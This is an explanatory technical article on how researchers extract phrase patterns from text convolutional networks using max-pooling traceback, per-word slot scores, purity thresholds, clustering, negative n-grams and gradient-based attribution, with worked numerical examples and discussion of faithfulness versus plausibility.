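# Extracting phrase patterns from text convolutional networks with attribution methods

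## Text convolutional networks and what it means to extract a phrase

A text convolutional network is a neural network that classifies a text by scoring short sequences of neighbouring words. An n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring words or characters, so "not very good" is a 3-gram of words. Researchers have used these networks to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and questions by the type of answer they need. Because the networks base their decisions on short sequences, many researchers have also tried to list the phrases that a trained network relies on. They usually use attribution methods, which give each word a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. The main dispute is whether the resulting lists describe what the network computes or only look sensible to readers.

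### From a sentence to a prediction

The network first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector of numbers that stands for that word. Words with similar uses have similar embeddings. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) used embeddings of 300 numbers, which word2vec had produced from 100 billion words of Google News.

A filter, which is a learned vector of weights, then slides over the sentence and scores every n-gram of one fixed length, usually two to five words. To compute each score, the network joins the embeddings of the words in the window end to end, multiplies each number by the matching weight in the filter and adds up the products. Max-pooling keeps only the filter's highest score in the text, and the n-gram with this score is the filter's winning n-gram. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces the score with zero if it is negative. For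 each class, a linear output layer multiplies the number from each filter by a weight and adds up the results. This sum is the class's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, write the whole computation in three lines:

F_ij = ⟨u_i, f_j⟩

p_j = ReLU(max_i F_ij)

o = softmax(Wp)

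Here u_i is the n-gram that starts at position i, written as one long vector of embeddings, and f_j is the j-th filter. The angle brackets stand for the multiply-and-add step, so F_ij is filter j's score for the n-gram at position i. The number p_j is filter j's output after max-pooling and ReLU, and p is the vector of these outputs. W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per filter. The logits are the entries of Wp, and o holds the class probabilities. A network with filters of several widths runs them side by side and joins their pooled outputs into one vector. Kim's version adds a constant to each filter's scores and applies the ReLU before the pooling. When the highest score is positive, neither change affects which n-gram has it, because the constant is the same for every n-gram and the ReLU keeps positive scores in order.

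Take the invented review "the battery died after a week". It contains four 3-grams. Suppose one filter gives them these scores:

| 3-gram | Score |
|---|---|
| the battery died | 1.1 |
| battery died after | 2.9 |
| died after a | 0.4 |
| after a week | −0.6 |

The 3-gram "battery died after" has the highest score, 2.9. If the output layer weights this filter by 0.8 for the class "negative" and −0.5 for "positive", the filter adds 2.32 to the "negative" logit and subtracts 1.45 from the "positive" logit. The other three 3-grams add nothing through this filter.

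Training on labelled texts sets the filters and the output weights together, and can also adjust the embeddings. No one specifies which phrases a filter should score highly. A filter works on vectors rather than words, so it gives similar scores to phrases with similar embeddings, including phrases that never occurred in the training texts. The embeddings therefore affect which phrases a filter can distinguish. In the word2vec embeddings Kim used, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", because the two words occur in similar contexts. After training on film reviews adjusted the embeddings, the nearest neighbour was "terrible".

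### Why the design suggests a reading in phrases

Every positive pooled number comes from exactly one n-gram, and every logit is a sum with one term per filter. The logit for "negative" can therefore be written as a list of n-grams, each with the exact amount it added or subtracted. Few neural networks can be broken down so simply. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2014) points out that max-pooling cannot distinguish whether a feature occurs once or several times, and that it discards the order in which features occur. The list can therefore leave out counts and order without losing any information that was available to the output layer.

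The same design works on characters. In *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2016) ran filters one to seven characters wide over the spelling of each word, as the first stage of a model that predicts the next word. They describe a filter as "essentially picking out a character n-gram".

Tracing each filter's maximum back to its n-gram does not by itself produce a short list of important phrases. The film-review sentences in Kim's data averaged 20 words. A sentence of that length contains 51 n-grams of the widths Kim's network used (18 3-grams, 17 4-grams and 16 5-grams). The network had 300 filters, roughly six for each n-gram, so the selected n-grams can easily cover the whole sentence. Some must be selected only because nothing else in the text scored higher, which is why Jacovi and colleagues set a threshold for each filter.

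Locating an n-gram also doesn't explain why it scored highest. The output layer receives only the score, so if a filter gives both "battery died after" and "total waste of" 2.9, they have the same effect on the output. The top-scoring n-gram in one text is only a sample of what the filter scores highly. The total score also doesn't show whether "battery" or "died" produced it, although it can be split exactly into one slot score per word.

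In deeper convolutional networks, it is harder to trace a filter's score to a single n-gram. When a filter of width 3 runs over the output of another filter of width 3, its score depends on five words. The network of Kalchbrenner and colleagues also pools between layers, keeping several of the highest values in their original order. A filter in the second layer can then combine n-grams from distant parts of the sentence, so a high score may come from several separate n-grams.

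Contextual embeddings cause a different difficulty. BERT is a transformer, a network in which each word's vector takes in information from the other words. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) explains that BERT models the context on both sides of a word at every layer. Some researchers place convolutional filters on top of BERT's vectors, in one case to study censorship. In the sentence "I expected it to be very good and it was not", ordinary word embeddings give a filter over "very good" the same two vectors as in any other sentence, whereas BERT's vectors for those words already depend on the "not" at the end. The winning window still shows where the score arose, but words outside the window also affected it.

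### Where the design came from

Convolution over a sequence goes back to time-delay neural networks, which Waibel and colleagues introduced in 1989 for recognising speech sounds. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), Collobert, Weston and colleagues applied it to sentences, using embeddings, a convolutional layer and max-pooling to replace hand-made linguistic features with features learned from nearly raw words. One task was semantic role labelling, which means marking who did what to whom. They chose the maximum over the average because most words in a sentence have no influence on the role of a given word. They also plotted, for an example sentence, how many of the network's 300 pooled features came from each word position. Most came from around the verb in question and the word to be labelled. The plot thus traced pooled features back to word positions, but it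 did not list phrases.

Kalchbrenner and colleagues used the single-layer design as a baseline in their 2014 comparison. It reached 37.4% accuracy on film reviews with five grades of sentiment, against 48.5% for their deeper network, and they thought the likely cause was that max-pooling discards too much. Kim's results a few months later make that explanation doubtful. Kim got 45.0% on the same task with essentially the same architecture and randomly initialised embeddings, and attributed the improvement to having more filters and several filter widths. Using word2vec embeddings that training could adjust raised accuracy to 48.0%. Kim's networks also beat the best earlier results on four of seven benchmark tasks, so there was little reason to give up the simpler design, which is also easier to trace.

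Kalchbrenner and colleagues also published an early list of extracted phrases. For each of the 288 feature detectors in the first layer of a sentiment network, they ranked all 7-grams in the validation and test sets by how strongly the detector responded, and they printed the top five for four detectors. One of the four responded to positive wording, one to negative wording, one to phrases with "not" and one to phrases with "too". These lists show what makes a detector respond, but not how much the detector mattered to any prediction.

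### Attribution, faithfulness and coverage

Attribution provides that link to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from the input features. For a text classifier, the features are usually words and the prediction is a logit. In the battery example, a method might divide the 2.32 from the winning n-gram into 0.30 for "battery", 1.90 for "died" and 0.12 for "after". Other methods start from gradients, which measure how the logit changes when an embedding changes slightly.

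Attribution methods can disagree because a word's contribution depends on a choice, such as what the network would have received if the word were absent, and this choice differs between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that an attribution is not in general a causal effect, which is the change that would result from intervening on the feature. Two researchers may therefore extract different phrases from the same network, and they would need further tests to find out what would happen if those phrases were removed.

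An attribution explains one prediction, but a list of phrases is normally meant to describe the whole model. Jacovi and colleagues call the first aim prediction interpretability and the second model interpretability. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) sorts the work at a 2018 workshop by the same distinction, and also calls the two aims "local introspection" and "global introspection". For example, "The network classified this review as negative largely because of 'battery died after'" explains one prediction, while "The network detects complaints about batteries" describes the model and needs evidence from many reviews. A pattern is a phrase, or a group of similar phrases, that someone reports as something the network detects across many texts. To get from attributions to patterns, someone must also decide which phrases to keep and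 which to group together, and the network does not determine those choices.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the network computed, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation. This would be worse for the judge than an explanation that looked odd, because it would give no reason for doubt.

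An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct predictions, but the highlights would have no connection to the classifier's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation or human-provided correct answers. In a list of extracted phrases, "terrible acting" would look right as a pattern for negative film reviews whether or not the network relied on it.

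Jacovi and Goldberg are also wary of models that seem interpretable by design, and treat that interpretability as a claim that needs proof. The same caution applies to text convolutional networks. The trace from a pooled number to its n-gram is exact, but the step from that n-gram to "the network detects this phrase" is an interpretation that could be wrong. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, and someone who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than requiring perfection. For example, a set of patterns might be faithful enough for short product reviews but misleading for long ones.

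A list of patterns can be faithful and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Coverage is the share of the network's decisions, or of the evidence behind them, that the extracted patterns account for. If the listed patterns appear among the winning n-grams in only 300 of the 1,000 reviews that a network labels negative, they account for at most 30% of those decisions. One can also measure coverage on the logits. If the positive contributions to the "negative" logit add up to 10 in a review and the n-grams that match a listed pattern supply 4, coverage of the evidence in that review is 40%. Jacovi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the share of a filter's pooled n-grams that pass its threshold.

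### Present use

Transformers now lead text classification. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (2025) compares twelve classifiers on 22 datasets and recommends large language models where the best results justify the cost. It recommends smaller transformers such as RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for the best balance of quality and cost, and logistic regression or support vector machines, which are older, simpler methods, where resources are scarce. Convolutional networks do not appear in its recommendations. Smaller transformers remain strong competitors to large language models. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (2025) tests three approaches on six difficult tasks and finds BERT-like models more suitable for most of them. One comparison in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the price of BERT-like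 models at about $7 to $11 per million requests, against $463 to $2,702 for prompting large language models.

Text convolutional networks are now used mostly where a small, fast model is enough. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which trains small models to imitate a large safety classifier and run on ordinary processors, still calls Kim's network "a cheap shallow baseline". *Minerva* (2026), a project that trains language models to analyse cyber threats, uses a text convolutional network to filter the models' responses by the quality of their reasoning. The network is close to Kim's design, with 384 filters at each of the widths 3, 4 and 5, and reads up to 1,024 words of a response. On a validation set of 6,400 good and 6,400 bad responses, it classified 82.6% correctly, accepting 1,206 of the bad responses and rejecting 1,025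 of the good ones.

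## Tracing filter scores back to n-grams

The simplest way to extract phrases from a text convolutional network is to trace a class score back through the output layer and max pooling. Each filter's pooled score comes from the n-gram that scores highest on that filter. Multiplying the pooled score by the output weight that links the filter to the class gives the n-gram's contribution to the class score. If the same n-gram scores highest on several filters, its contributions are added together, and the n-grams are then ranked by their totals.

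Suppose a network with four filters of width 3 reads the review "the battery died after a week":

| Filter | Winning n-gram | Pooled score | Weight for "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | battery died after | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.32 |
| B | battery died after | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| C | after a week | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| D | the battery died | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.60 |

"Battery died after" has the highest total, at 3.22, followed by "after a week" at 0.35 and "the battery died" at −0.60. The three totals add up to 2.97, which is the "negative" logit minus any constant in the output layer.

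The ranking can still mislead, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A filter with a weight of 0.8 for both "negative" and "positive" raises both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, yet its n-gram may rank high for "negative". With two classes, multiplying the pooled score by the difference between the two weights corrects this. If filter A has a weight of −0.5 for "positive", the difference is 1.3, and its n-gram widens the gap between the logits by 3.77.

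### Representative phrases for relations

Dos Santos, Xiang and Zhou (2015) made early use of this traceback in *Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network classifies the relation between two marked nouns in a sentence. In "The introduction in the book is a summary", for example, "introduction" and "book" have the relation Component-Whole. The dataset, SemEval-2010 Task 8, has 10,717 sentences, nine relations and a class "Other" for everything else. The order of the nouns matters, so a cause followed by its effect is a different class from an effect followed by its cause.

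The network had 1,000 filters of width 3. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.1, higher than any previously published result on this dataset. For each test sentence that the network classified correctly, dos Santos and colleagues traced the 1,000 pooled values back to their 3-grams and added up each 3-gram's contributions to the class score. They chose the 3-gram with the largest sum to represent the sentence, then ranked the chosen 3-grams for each relation. If a 3-gram represented several sentences, they added its contributions together, so a frequent phrase with a modest effect could outrank a rare phrase with a large one.

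Most of the top five 3-grams for each relation make sense to a reader. In these 3-grams, e1 and e2 stand for the first and second nouns. The Cause-Effect list includes "e1 resulted in" when the cause comes first and "e2 caused by" when the effect comes first. For Entity-Origin, "away from the" ranks first in one direction and "the source of" in the other. Dos Santos and colleagues called the lists "a step towards the extraction of meaningful knowledge" from such networks.

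Some entries are less informative. "Of the e2" is among the top five for Component-Whole, Member-Collection and Product-Producer, so it can hardly be what separates these three relations. The procedure analyzes one class score at a time, so it cannot show whether a 3-gram separates one class from another. A 3-gram's score can also change with its position in the sentence, because the network's input for each word included two vectors that encoded the word's distance from the two nouns.

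The network also applied the hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie between −1 and 1, where Kim's network used a ReLU. A pooled value was therefore negative when a filter's scores for all the 3-grams in a sentence were negative. If the class weight was also negative, the product of the weight and the pooled value was positive, and the traceback attributed it to a 3-gram whose score was only the least negative in the sentence.

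### Deliberate and accidental n-grams

Jacovi and colleagues divide the winning n-grams into deliberate ones, which the filter scores highly, and accidental ones, which score low but win because the other n-grams score even lower. In one example, a small network with ten filters, trained on reviews of electronic products, was given a review praising a product that "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Six filters supported the class "negative", and their winning n-grams included "fits perfectly ." and "good protection". Tracing the scores back without separating deliberate from accidental n-grams would list both phrases as evidence that the review was negative.

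To separate the two kinds, Jacovi and colleagues look for a threshold for each filter. They first assign each filter a class identity, which is the class for which it has the largest output weight. They then run the network over many texts and record two things for each text: the filter's pooled score, x, and whether the network's prediction matched the filter's class identity, y. The purity of a filter f at a threshold t is the share of matches among the texts in which the filter reached the threshold:

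purity(f, t) = |{(x, y) : x ≥ t and y = true}| / |{(x, y) : x ≥ t}|

The filter's threshold is the lowest value at which purity is high enough. Jacovi and colleagues found that a purity of 0.75 worked well. Suppose a filter with the class identity "negative" produces these scores in eight reviews:

| Pooled score | Network predicts "negative" | Purity with the threshold at this score |
|---|---|---|
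| 3.4 | yes | 1.00 |
| 3.0 | yes | 1.00 |
| 2.9 | yes | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | no | 0.75 |
| 1.8 | yes | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | no | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | no | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.63 |

The threshold is 1.8, the lowest score with a purity of at least 0.75. Five of the eight winning n-grams pass it and count as deliberate.

Jacovi and colleagues then tested whether the network needs the values below the thresholds. In a network trained on about 10,000 short film reviews, they replaced the ReLU with a function that sets every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. At a purity of 0.75, this removed roughly 44% of the pooled values (the paper's introduction says 40%), and accuracy rose slightly. Results on the electronics reviews were similar. One filter in the film-review network was almost useless, since its threshold removed 99.99% of its values.

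This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changed the network and measured the result. The network can classify about as well without the low values, but removing them may still have changed individual predictions, because accuracy stays the same when as many predictions become wrong as become right. The paper also reports no comparison with removing the same number of values another way, such as at random. If the network has redundant filters, that might not reduce accuracy much either.

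Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that accidental n-grams still influence the decision. They are right about single predictions. In the battery example, "after a week" adds 0.35 to the logit whether or not its score of 0.7 is below filter C's threshold, and in a close case 0.35 could change the prediction. A threshold is therefore better suited to describing what a filter responds to in general. An explanation of a single prediction that uses a threshold to leave out n-grams should also give their total contribution.

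They also point out that the method doesn't account for several filters selecting the same n-gram. An n-gram that fails one filter's threshold may pass another's, so Jacovi and colleagues' conclusion that 44% of the n-grams drop out as well doesn't follow. Shared n-grams are common. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) notes that near-duplicate filters become more frequent as the number of filters grows, and that they can select the same n-gram. Its method merges the repeated n-grams and adds their scores, much as dos Santos and colleagues did in 2015.

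The purity level does not carry over easily to other tasks. All the datasets that Jacovi and colleagues used have equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a filter unrelated to the prediction has a purity of about 0.5. If a network labels 80% of texts "negative", an unrelated filter with that class identity has a purity of about 0.8 even at its lowest score, so the method discards nothing. With many classes, a filter may contribute to the right class and still never reach a purity of 0.75. Jacovi and colleagues also observe that each filter agrees less with the final decision when the network has more filters, so the same purity level discards more n-grams. They advise choosing the level on the training or validation data.

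### Splitting a filter's score among its words

With embeddings of 50 numbers, a filter's score for a 3-gram is a sum of 150 products, of which the first 50 involve only the first word, the next 50 only the second and the last 50 only the third. Adding up each group separately gives one slot score per word:

⟨u, f⟩ = ⟨w_1, f(1)⟩ + ⟨w_2, f(2)⟩ + ⟨w_3, f(3)⟩

Here w_1 is the embedding of the first word and f(1) is the part of the filter applied to it. If the filter adds a constant, that constant is not attributed to any word. Multiplying a slot score by the output weight gives the word's contribution to the logit through that filter. Multiplying the word's embedding by the gradient of the logit gives the same number.

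Jacovi and colleagues print the slot scores of one filter from the electronics network, which scores expressions of satisfaction highly ("'m" is the second half of "I'm"):

| 3-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| 'm really not | 2.59 | 1.86 | −2.49 | 1.96 |
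| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

Replacing "really" with "not" changes the second slot's score from 1.86 to −3.40, which lowers the total by 5.26. "Pleased" still contributes 5.05. A word's score also depends on its slot. "Not" scores −2.60 in the first slot, −3.40 in the second and −2.49 in the third.

Within a slot, however, a word's score does not depend on its neighbours. "Not" in the second slot subtracts 3.40 whether the next word is "pleased" or "upset". "'m not upset" would therefore score 2.59 − 3.40 − 1.14 = −1.95, which is lower than the score for "'m really upset", although it expresses less dissatisfaction. Because this kind of filter cannot make "not" reverse the meaning of the next word, the network would need other filters to handle "not upset".

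Since slots are independent, picking the best word for each slot also gives the highest-scoring n-gram that the vocabulary allows. Jacovi and colleagues compared these n-grams with the best natural ones, meaning those that occur in real text. One filter's best natural 3-gram was "poorly designed junk", with slot scores of 5.47, 0.97 and 0.87 and a total of 7.31. Its best possible 3-gram was "poorly displaying landfill", which scored 10.28. Averaged over all filters in the electronics network, the best natural n-gram scored 30% less than the best possible one. The best natural n-grams almost never had the top word in every slot.

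Some gap is expected because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion 3-grams, and a corpus contains only a tiny fraction of them. Jacovi and colleagues give a related explanation for some odd top words, such as "crt" in the first slot of a filter for praise. If "crt" rarely appears next to other high-scoring words, max-pooling rarely selects its n-grams, so training does little to correct its score. A list of the highest-scoring words for each slot can therefore include words that had almost no effect on any prediction. Such words may still be a weakness, because inserting a few odd n-grams into a text could push filter scores beyond their usual range and cause a misclassification. Jacovi and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to future work.

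### Several kinds of phrase in one filter

Jacovi and colleagues propose two further reasons why some slots score low in natural n-grams. The first is that one filter may respond to several kinds of phrase, each relying on different slots. To examine this, they grouped the n-grams that passed a filter's threshold by their slot scores, using mean shift clustering. This method treats each n-gram as a point, moves each point towards the densest area nearby, and clusters the points that reach the same density peak. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but the result depends on how large an area counts as nearby.

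For one filter trained on Yelp business reviews, the method found two clusters of n-grams. The larger, with 83% of the n-grams, contains phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", and its average slot scores are 0.75, 1.97 and 2.79. The smaller, with 17%, contains phrases that begin with "go wrong", such as "go wrong when", and its averages are 2.87, 2.17 and 0.12. Both clusters raise the "positive" logit. The "go wrong" phrases do so because in these reviews they nearly always come from "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong".

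This example illustrates the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. The filter gives "go wrong" a high score, though it looks like a mistake as a pattern for positive reviews and a person tidying up the list might delete it. The score makes sense once one knows the phrases it comes from. A list of the top five or ten n-grams can also miss a filter's smaller cluster. Here the best "go wrong" phrase in the printed sample totals 9.90, close to the larger cluster's best of 10.01, but another filter's smaller cluster might score too low to make the list. Jacovi and colleagues write that a filter "often" detects several distinct families, but they print the clusters of only one filter and give no count across a network, so it is less clear how often filters divide in this way.

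Recent work on other text classifiers has found a similar problem with looking only at the strongest examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features, which researchers then label by looking at the texts that activate them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's highest activations often have a clear focus while its lower ones are noisier. One feature responded most strongly to texts about nuclear weapons and more weakly to texts about international conflict in general, so a label based only on the top examples would be too narrow.

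### Phrases that a filter rules out

As a second reason, Jacovi and colleagues propose that some slots rule words out. In the larger Yelp cluster, the first slot usually holds a word such as "was" or "a", or a punctuation mark, and contributes little. But no n-gram with "not" or "n't" in that slot passed the threshold, so the slot may matter mainly because it gives negations low scores.

To find such cases systematically, they start from high-scoring n-grams and search for n-grams that differ by only one or a few words but score below the threshold. They call these negative n-grams. For "is surprisingly good", which scores 9.42, the search found "is not good" (1.70), "is only good" (2.28) and "is no good" (3.22).

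An n-gram can fall below the threshold because it lacks a high-scoring word or because it contains a word with a strongly negative score. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish the two by checking whether the n-gram would pass without its negative slot scores. The slot scores in the table above imply that the filter's threshold is higher than 4.66, because "not very satisfied" is a negative n-gram. Without the −1.14 from "upset", "'m really upset" would score 4.45 and still fail, so it fails mainly because "pleased" is missing. Without the −3.40 from "not", "'m not pleased" would score 7.64. If the threshold is 6, for example, it fails only because of "not".

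Negative n-grams add information that a traceback cannot provide, because max-pooling usually discards a low-scoring n-gram in favor of a higher-scoring one, which keeps it out of the trace. Readers can also check them directly by changing a word and recomputing the scores from the weights. However, each negative n-gram describes only one filter. Whether a drop in that filter's score changes the prediction depends on which n-gram max-pooling selects instead, and on the other filters.

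Jacovi and colleagues combine these results into a description of each filter, which gives its class identity, its threshold with the purity and coverage, and its clusters. For each cluster, the description lists the top n-grams with their slot scores and negative n-grams. This is much more informative than a single top phrase, but describing even the 50 filters in their larger setting would take a long document.

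### Convolution attribution

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, extend the split among words to the class scores. The first step, which they call convolution attribution, divides each word's slot score by the filter's score for the n-gram, leaving out the filter's constant, so that the shares add up to 1. In "'m not pleased", the shares are 0.61 for "'m", −0.80 for "not" and 1.19 for "pleased". The second step is the familiar traceback, in which they keep each n-gram's score only for the filters where it was the highest of any n-gram, and multiply it by the output weights. They then multiply each word's shares by these contributions and add up the results over all n-grams that contain the word to get its value for each class.

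Jacovi and colleagues' slot scores connect input words with n-gram features, although Cheng and colleagues write that they did not make this connection. If the filters have no constant, slot scores and Cheng and colleagues' method give the same numbers, because dividing by the filter's score and then multiplying by it changes nothing. Cheng and colleagues add a sum over all filters and n-grams, which gives one value per word and class.

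If the filters have a constant, convolution attribution divides it among the words in proportion to their slot scores, which can distort the result. Suppose two words have slot scores of 3.0 and −2.9, and the constant is 1.0. The slot scores sum to 0.1, so the filter's score is 1.1 and the words' shares are 30 and −29. Multiplied by 1.1, the shares become 33 and −31.9, about eleven times the original slot scores. Cheng and colleagues give all words equal shares when the sum is very close to zero, but 0.1 may not be close enough to trigger this rule. Reporting the constant separately avoids the problem.

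Cheng and colleagues also warn that their split may not match the network's behaviour if a filter gives every n-gram a negative score. They suggest adding a ReLU after the convolution to set such scores to zero.

They then turned the word values into patterns by keeping the words with a positive value for a class and replacing the others with asterisks. In a task that sorts questions by the type of answer, their network classified "how long would it take to get from earth to mars ?" as a question about a number, with a probability above 0.99 and the pattern "how long *". For the same question, the class "entity" had a probability below 0.01 and the pattern "* * * it take". When they searched the training set for the second pattern, they found "what does it take to become a lawyer ?", which is labeled "entity".

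Cheng and colleagues suggest that such matches explain how the network learned a pattern and could help someone find misleading training examples. The matches are plausible sources of the pattern, but only retraining without them would show whether the network learned it from them, and the paper reports no such test. Its evidence for the explanations is a few examples, some shown alongside another network's attention weights. The paper gives more extensive evidence on accuracy. The network did better than a version of Kim's on four of five English tasks and slightly worse on the question task (89.5% against 91.2%), so it lost little accuracy by being traceable.

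### Where the exact reading stops

The findings about thresholds, clusters and negative n-grams come from a narrow range of networks. Jacovi and colleagues trained theirs to classify reviews as positive or negative, using three datasets. Their networks were much smaller than Kim's, with filters two to four words wide, 50-dimensional embeddings, and either 10 or 50 filters. Negation and words such as "very" are important in reviews, and slots that rule words out might be less useful in a filter that learned to recognise topics.

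The arithmetic of traceback and slot scores applies to any network with one convolutional layer over word embeddings, max-pooling and a linear output. Researchers still train such networks. For example, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in Bangla, uses 100 filters at each of the widths 2, 3 and 4, followed by max-pooling and a single softmax layer.

A filter's score in a second convolutional layer does not split directly among words, because its slot scores belong to n-grams rather than single words. If there is a ReLU between the layers, passing these scores on to the words requires an additional rule.

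A hidden layer between the pooling and the output causes a similar problem. Suppose a hidden unit adds two pooled scores, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. The unit outputs 1 if both scores are 2, but 0 if either score drops to 0. Because the output depends on both n-grams being present, there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that a filter's contribution to a class is much harder to determine in such networks, and their method has been criticised by Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze for being limited to networks without a hidden layer.

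Work on interpreting these networks continued after 2018. Xu and Du (2020) presented *On the Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze handled hidden layers by passing the logit back through them with relevance propagation, which uses fixed rules to distribute a score layer by layer.

*Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2021) uses a different method, which relies on a ReLU network being linear while the same hidden units stay active. Texts that activate the same units form a region, and within a region each filter has a fixed weight for the output. One can then rank the filters by these weights and trace them to their n-grams as before. In the example of the hidden unit, both pooled scores have a weight of 1 while the unit is active, so each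 n-gram contributes 2. The remaining −3 is a constant that is not attributed to either n-gram.

The drawback is that a filter's importance now depends on the region. The paper compares three regions: a mixed region with both positive and negative texts, a positive region with an average output of 0.98, and a negative region with an average output of 0.01. Seven filters were important for positive texts in both the mixed and positive regions, and another seven were important for negative texts in both the mixed and negative regions. Part of the ranking therefore carries over from one region to another, but a phrase list for the whole network would have to combine lists that use different weights.

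## Gradient scores for words and phrases

Slot scores are exact, but calculating them requires the filter weights, the output weights and a record of which n-gram scored highest on each filter. Gradients take less work because the software already calculates how the error changes with every weight during training, and the same kind of backward pass can calculate how a logit changes with every number in the input. For a text classifier, this gives each word a gradient vector with one entry for each number in its embedding, so a 50-number embedding has a 50-number gradient.

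### Turning a gradient into a score

Ranking words requires a single score for each word, and the gradient norm provides one. It is the length of the gradient vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures how fast the logit would change if the word's embedding moved slightly in the direction that changes the logit most. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the word counts for or against the class.

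Gradient × input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. It estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed the same all the way. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the gradient for a word is (3, 4). The word scores 7 if its embedding is (1, 1) and 0 if its embedding is (4, −3), although the gradient's norm is 5 in both cases.

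The gradient often changes with the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem this causes with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, with a baseline of x = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1.

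For the word at position t, with the embedding w_t in the text x and w′_t in the baseline x′, the formula is:

IG_t = ⟨w_t − w′_t, ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂w_t (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα⟩

Integrated gradients divides the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline among the words. The scores always add up to that difference, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method integrates the gradient of F, the output to explain, as α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over usually 20 to 300 steps. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding, as *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) sets out.

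### Early uses on text

The earliest of these uses dates from the same year as Kim's network. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, classified film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. One convolutional network turned each sentence into a vector, and a second one combined the sentence vectors. To score the words, they approximated the loss, which is the measure of error used in training, by a first-order Taylor expansion. This replaces a curved function with a straight line that has the same slope at the given point:

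L(ỹ, f(x)) ≈ wᵀx + b

Here w contains one slope per word, and the absolute value of the slope is the word's score. Denil and colleagues set the label ỹ to the opposite of the network's prediction in order to produce the largest loss. With two classes, the slope of this loss is the probability of the predicted class times the slope of the gap between the two logits. The probability is the same for every word, so the words rank in the same order as they would if the logit gap were used instead of the loss. If ỹ were the predicted class, the multiplier would be the probability of the other class, and all the scores would be close to zero whenever the network was confident.

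Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, score each word by the absolute value of the dot product of its gradient and its embedding, which is the absolute value of gradient × input. They describe these scores as gradient magnitudes, but the scores are not gradient norms. They score sentences the same way, using sentence vectors in place of embeddings. Because the score is an absolute value, a sentence that counts against the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it.

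To test the ranking, they kept only the highest-scoring sentences of each review and classified these extracts with Naïve Bayes, a simple method based on word frequencies that they had trained on full reviews. The 2014 paper with five authors gives these accuracies:

| Share of sentences kept | Highest-scoring sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.03% | 83.03% |
| 50% | 83.53% | 79.79% |
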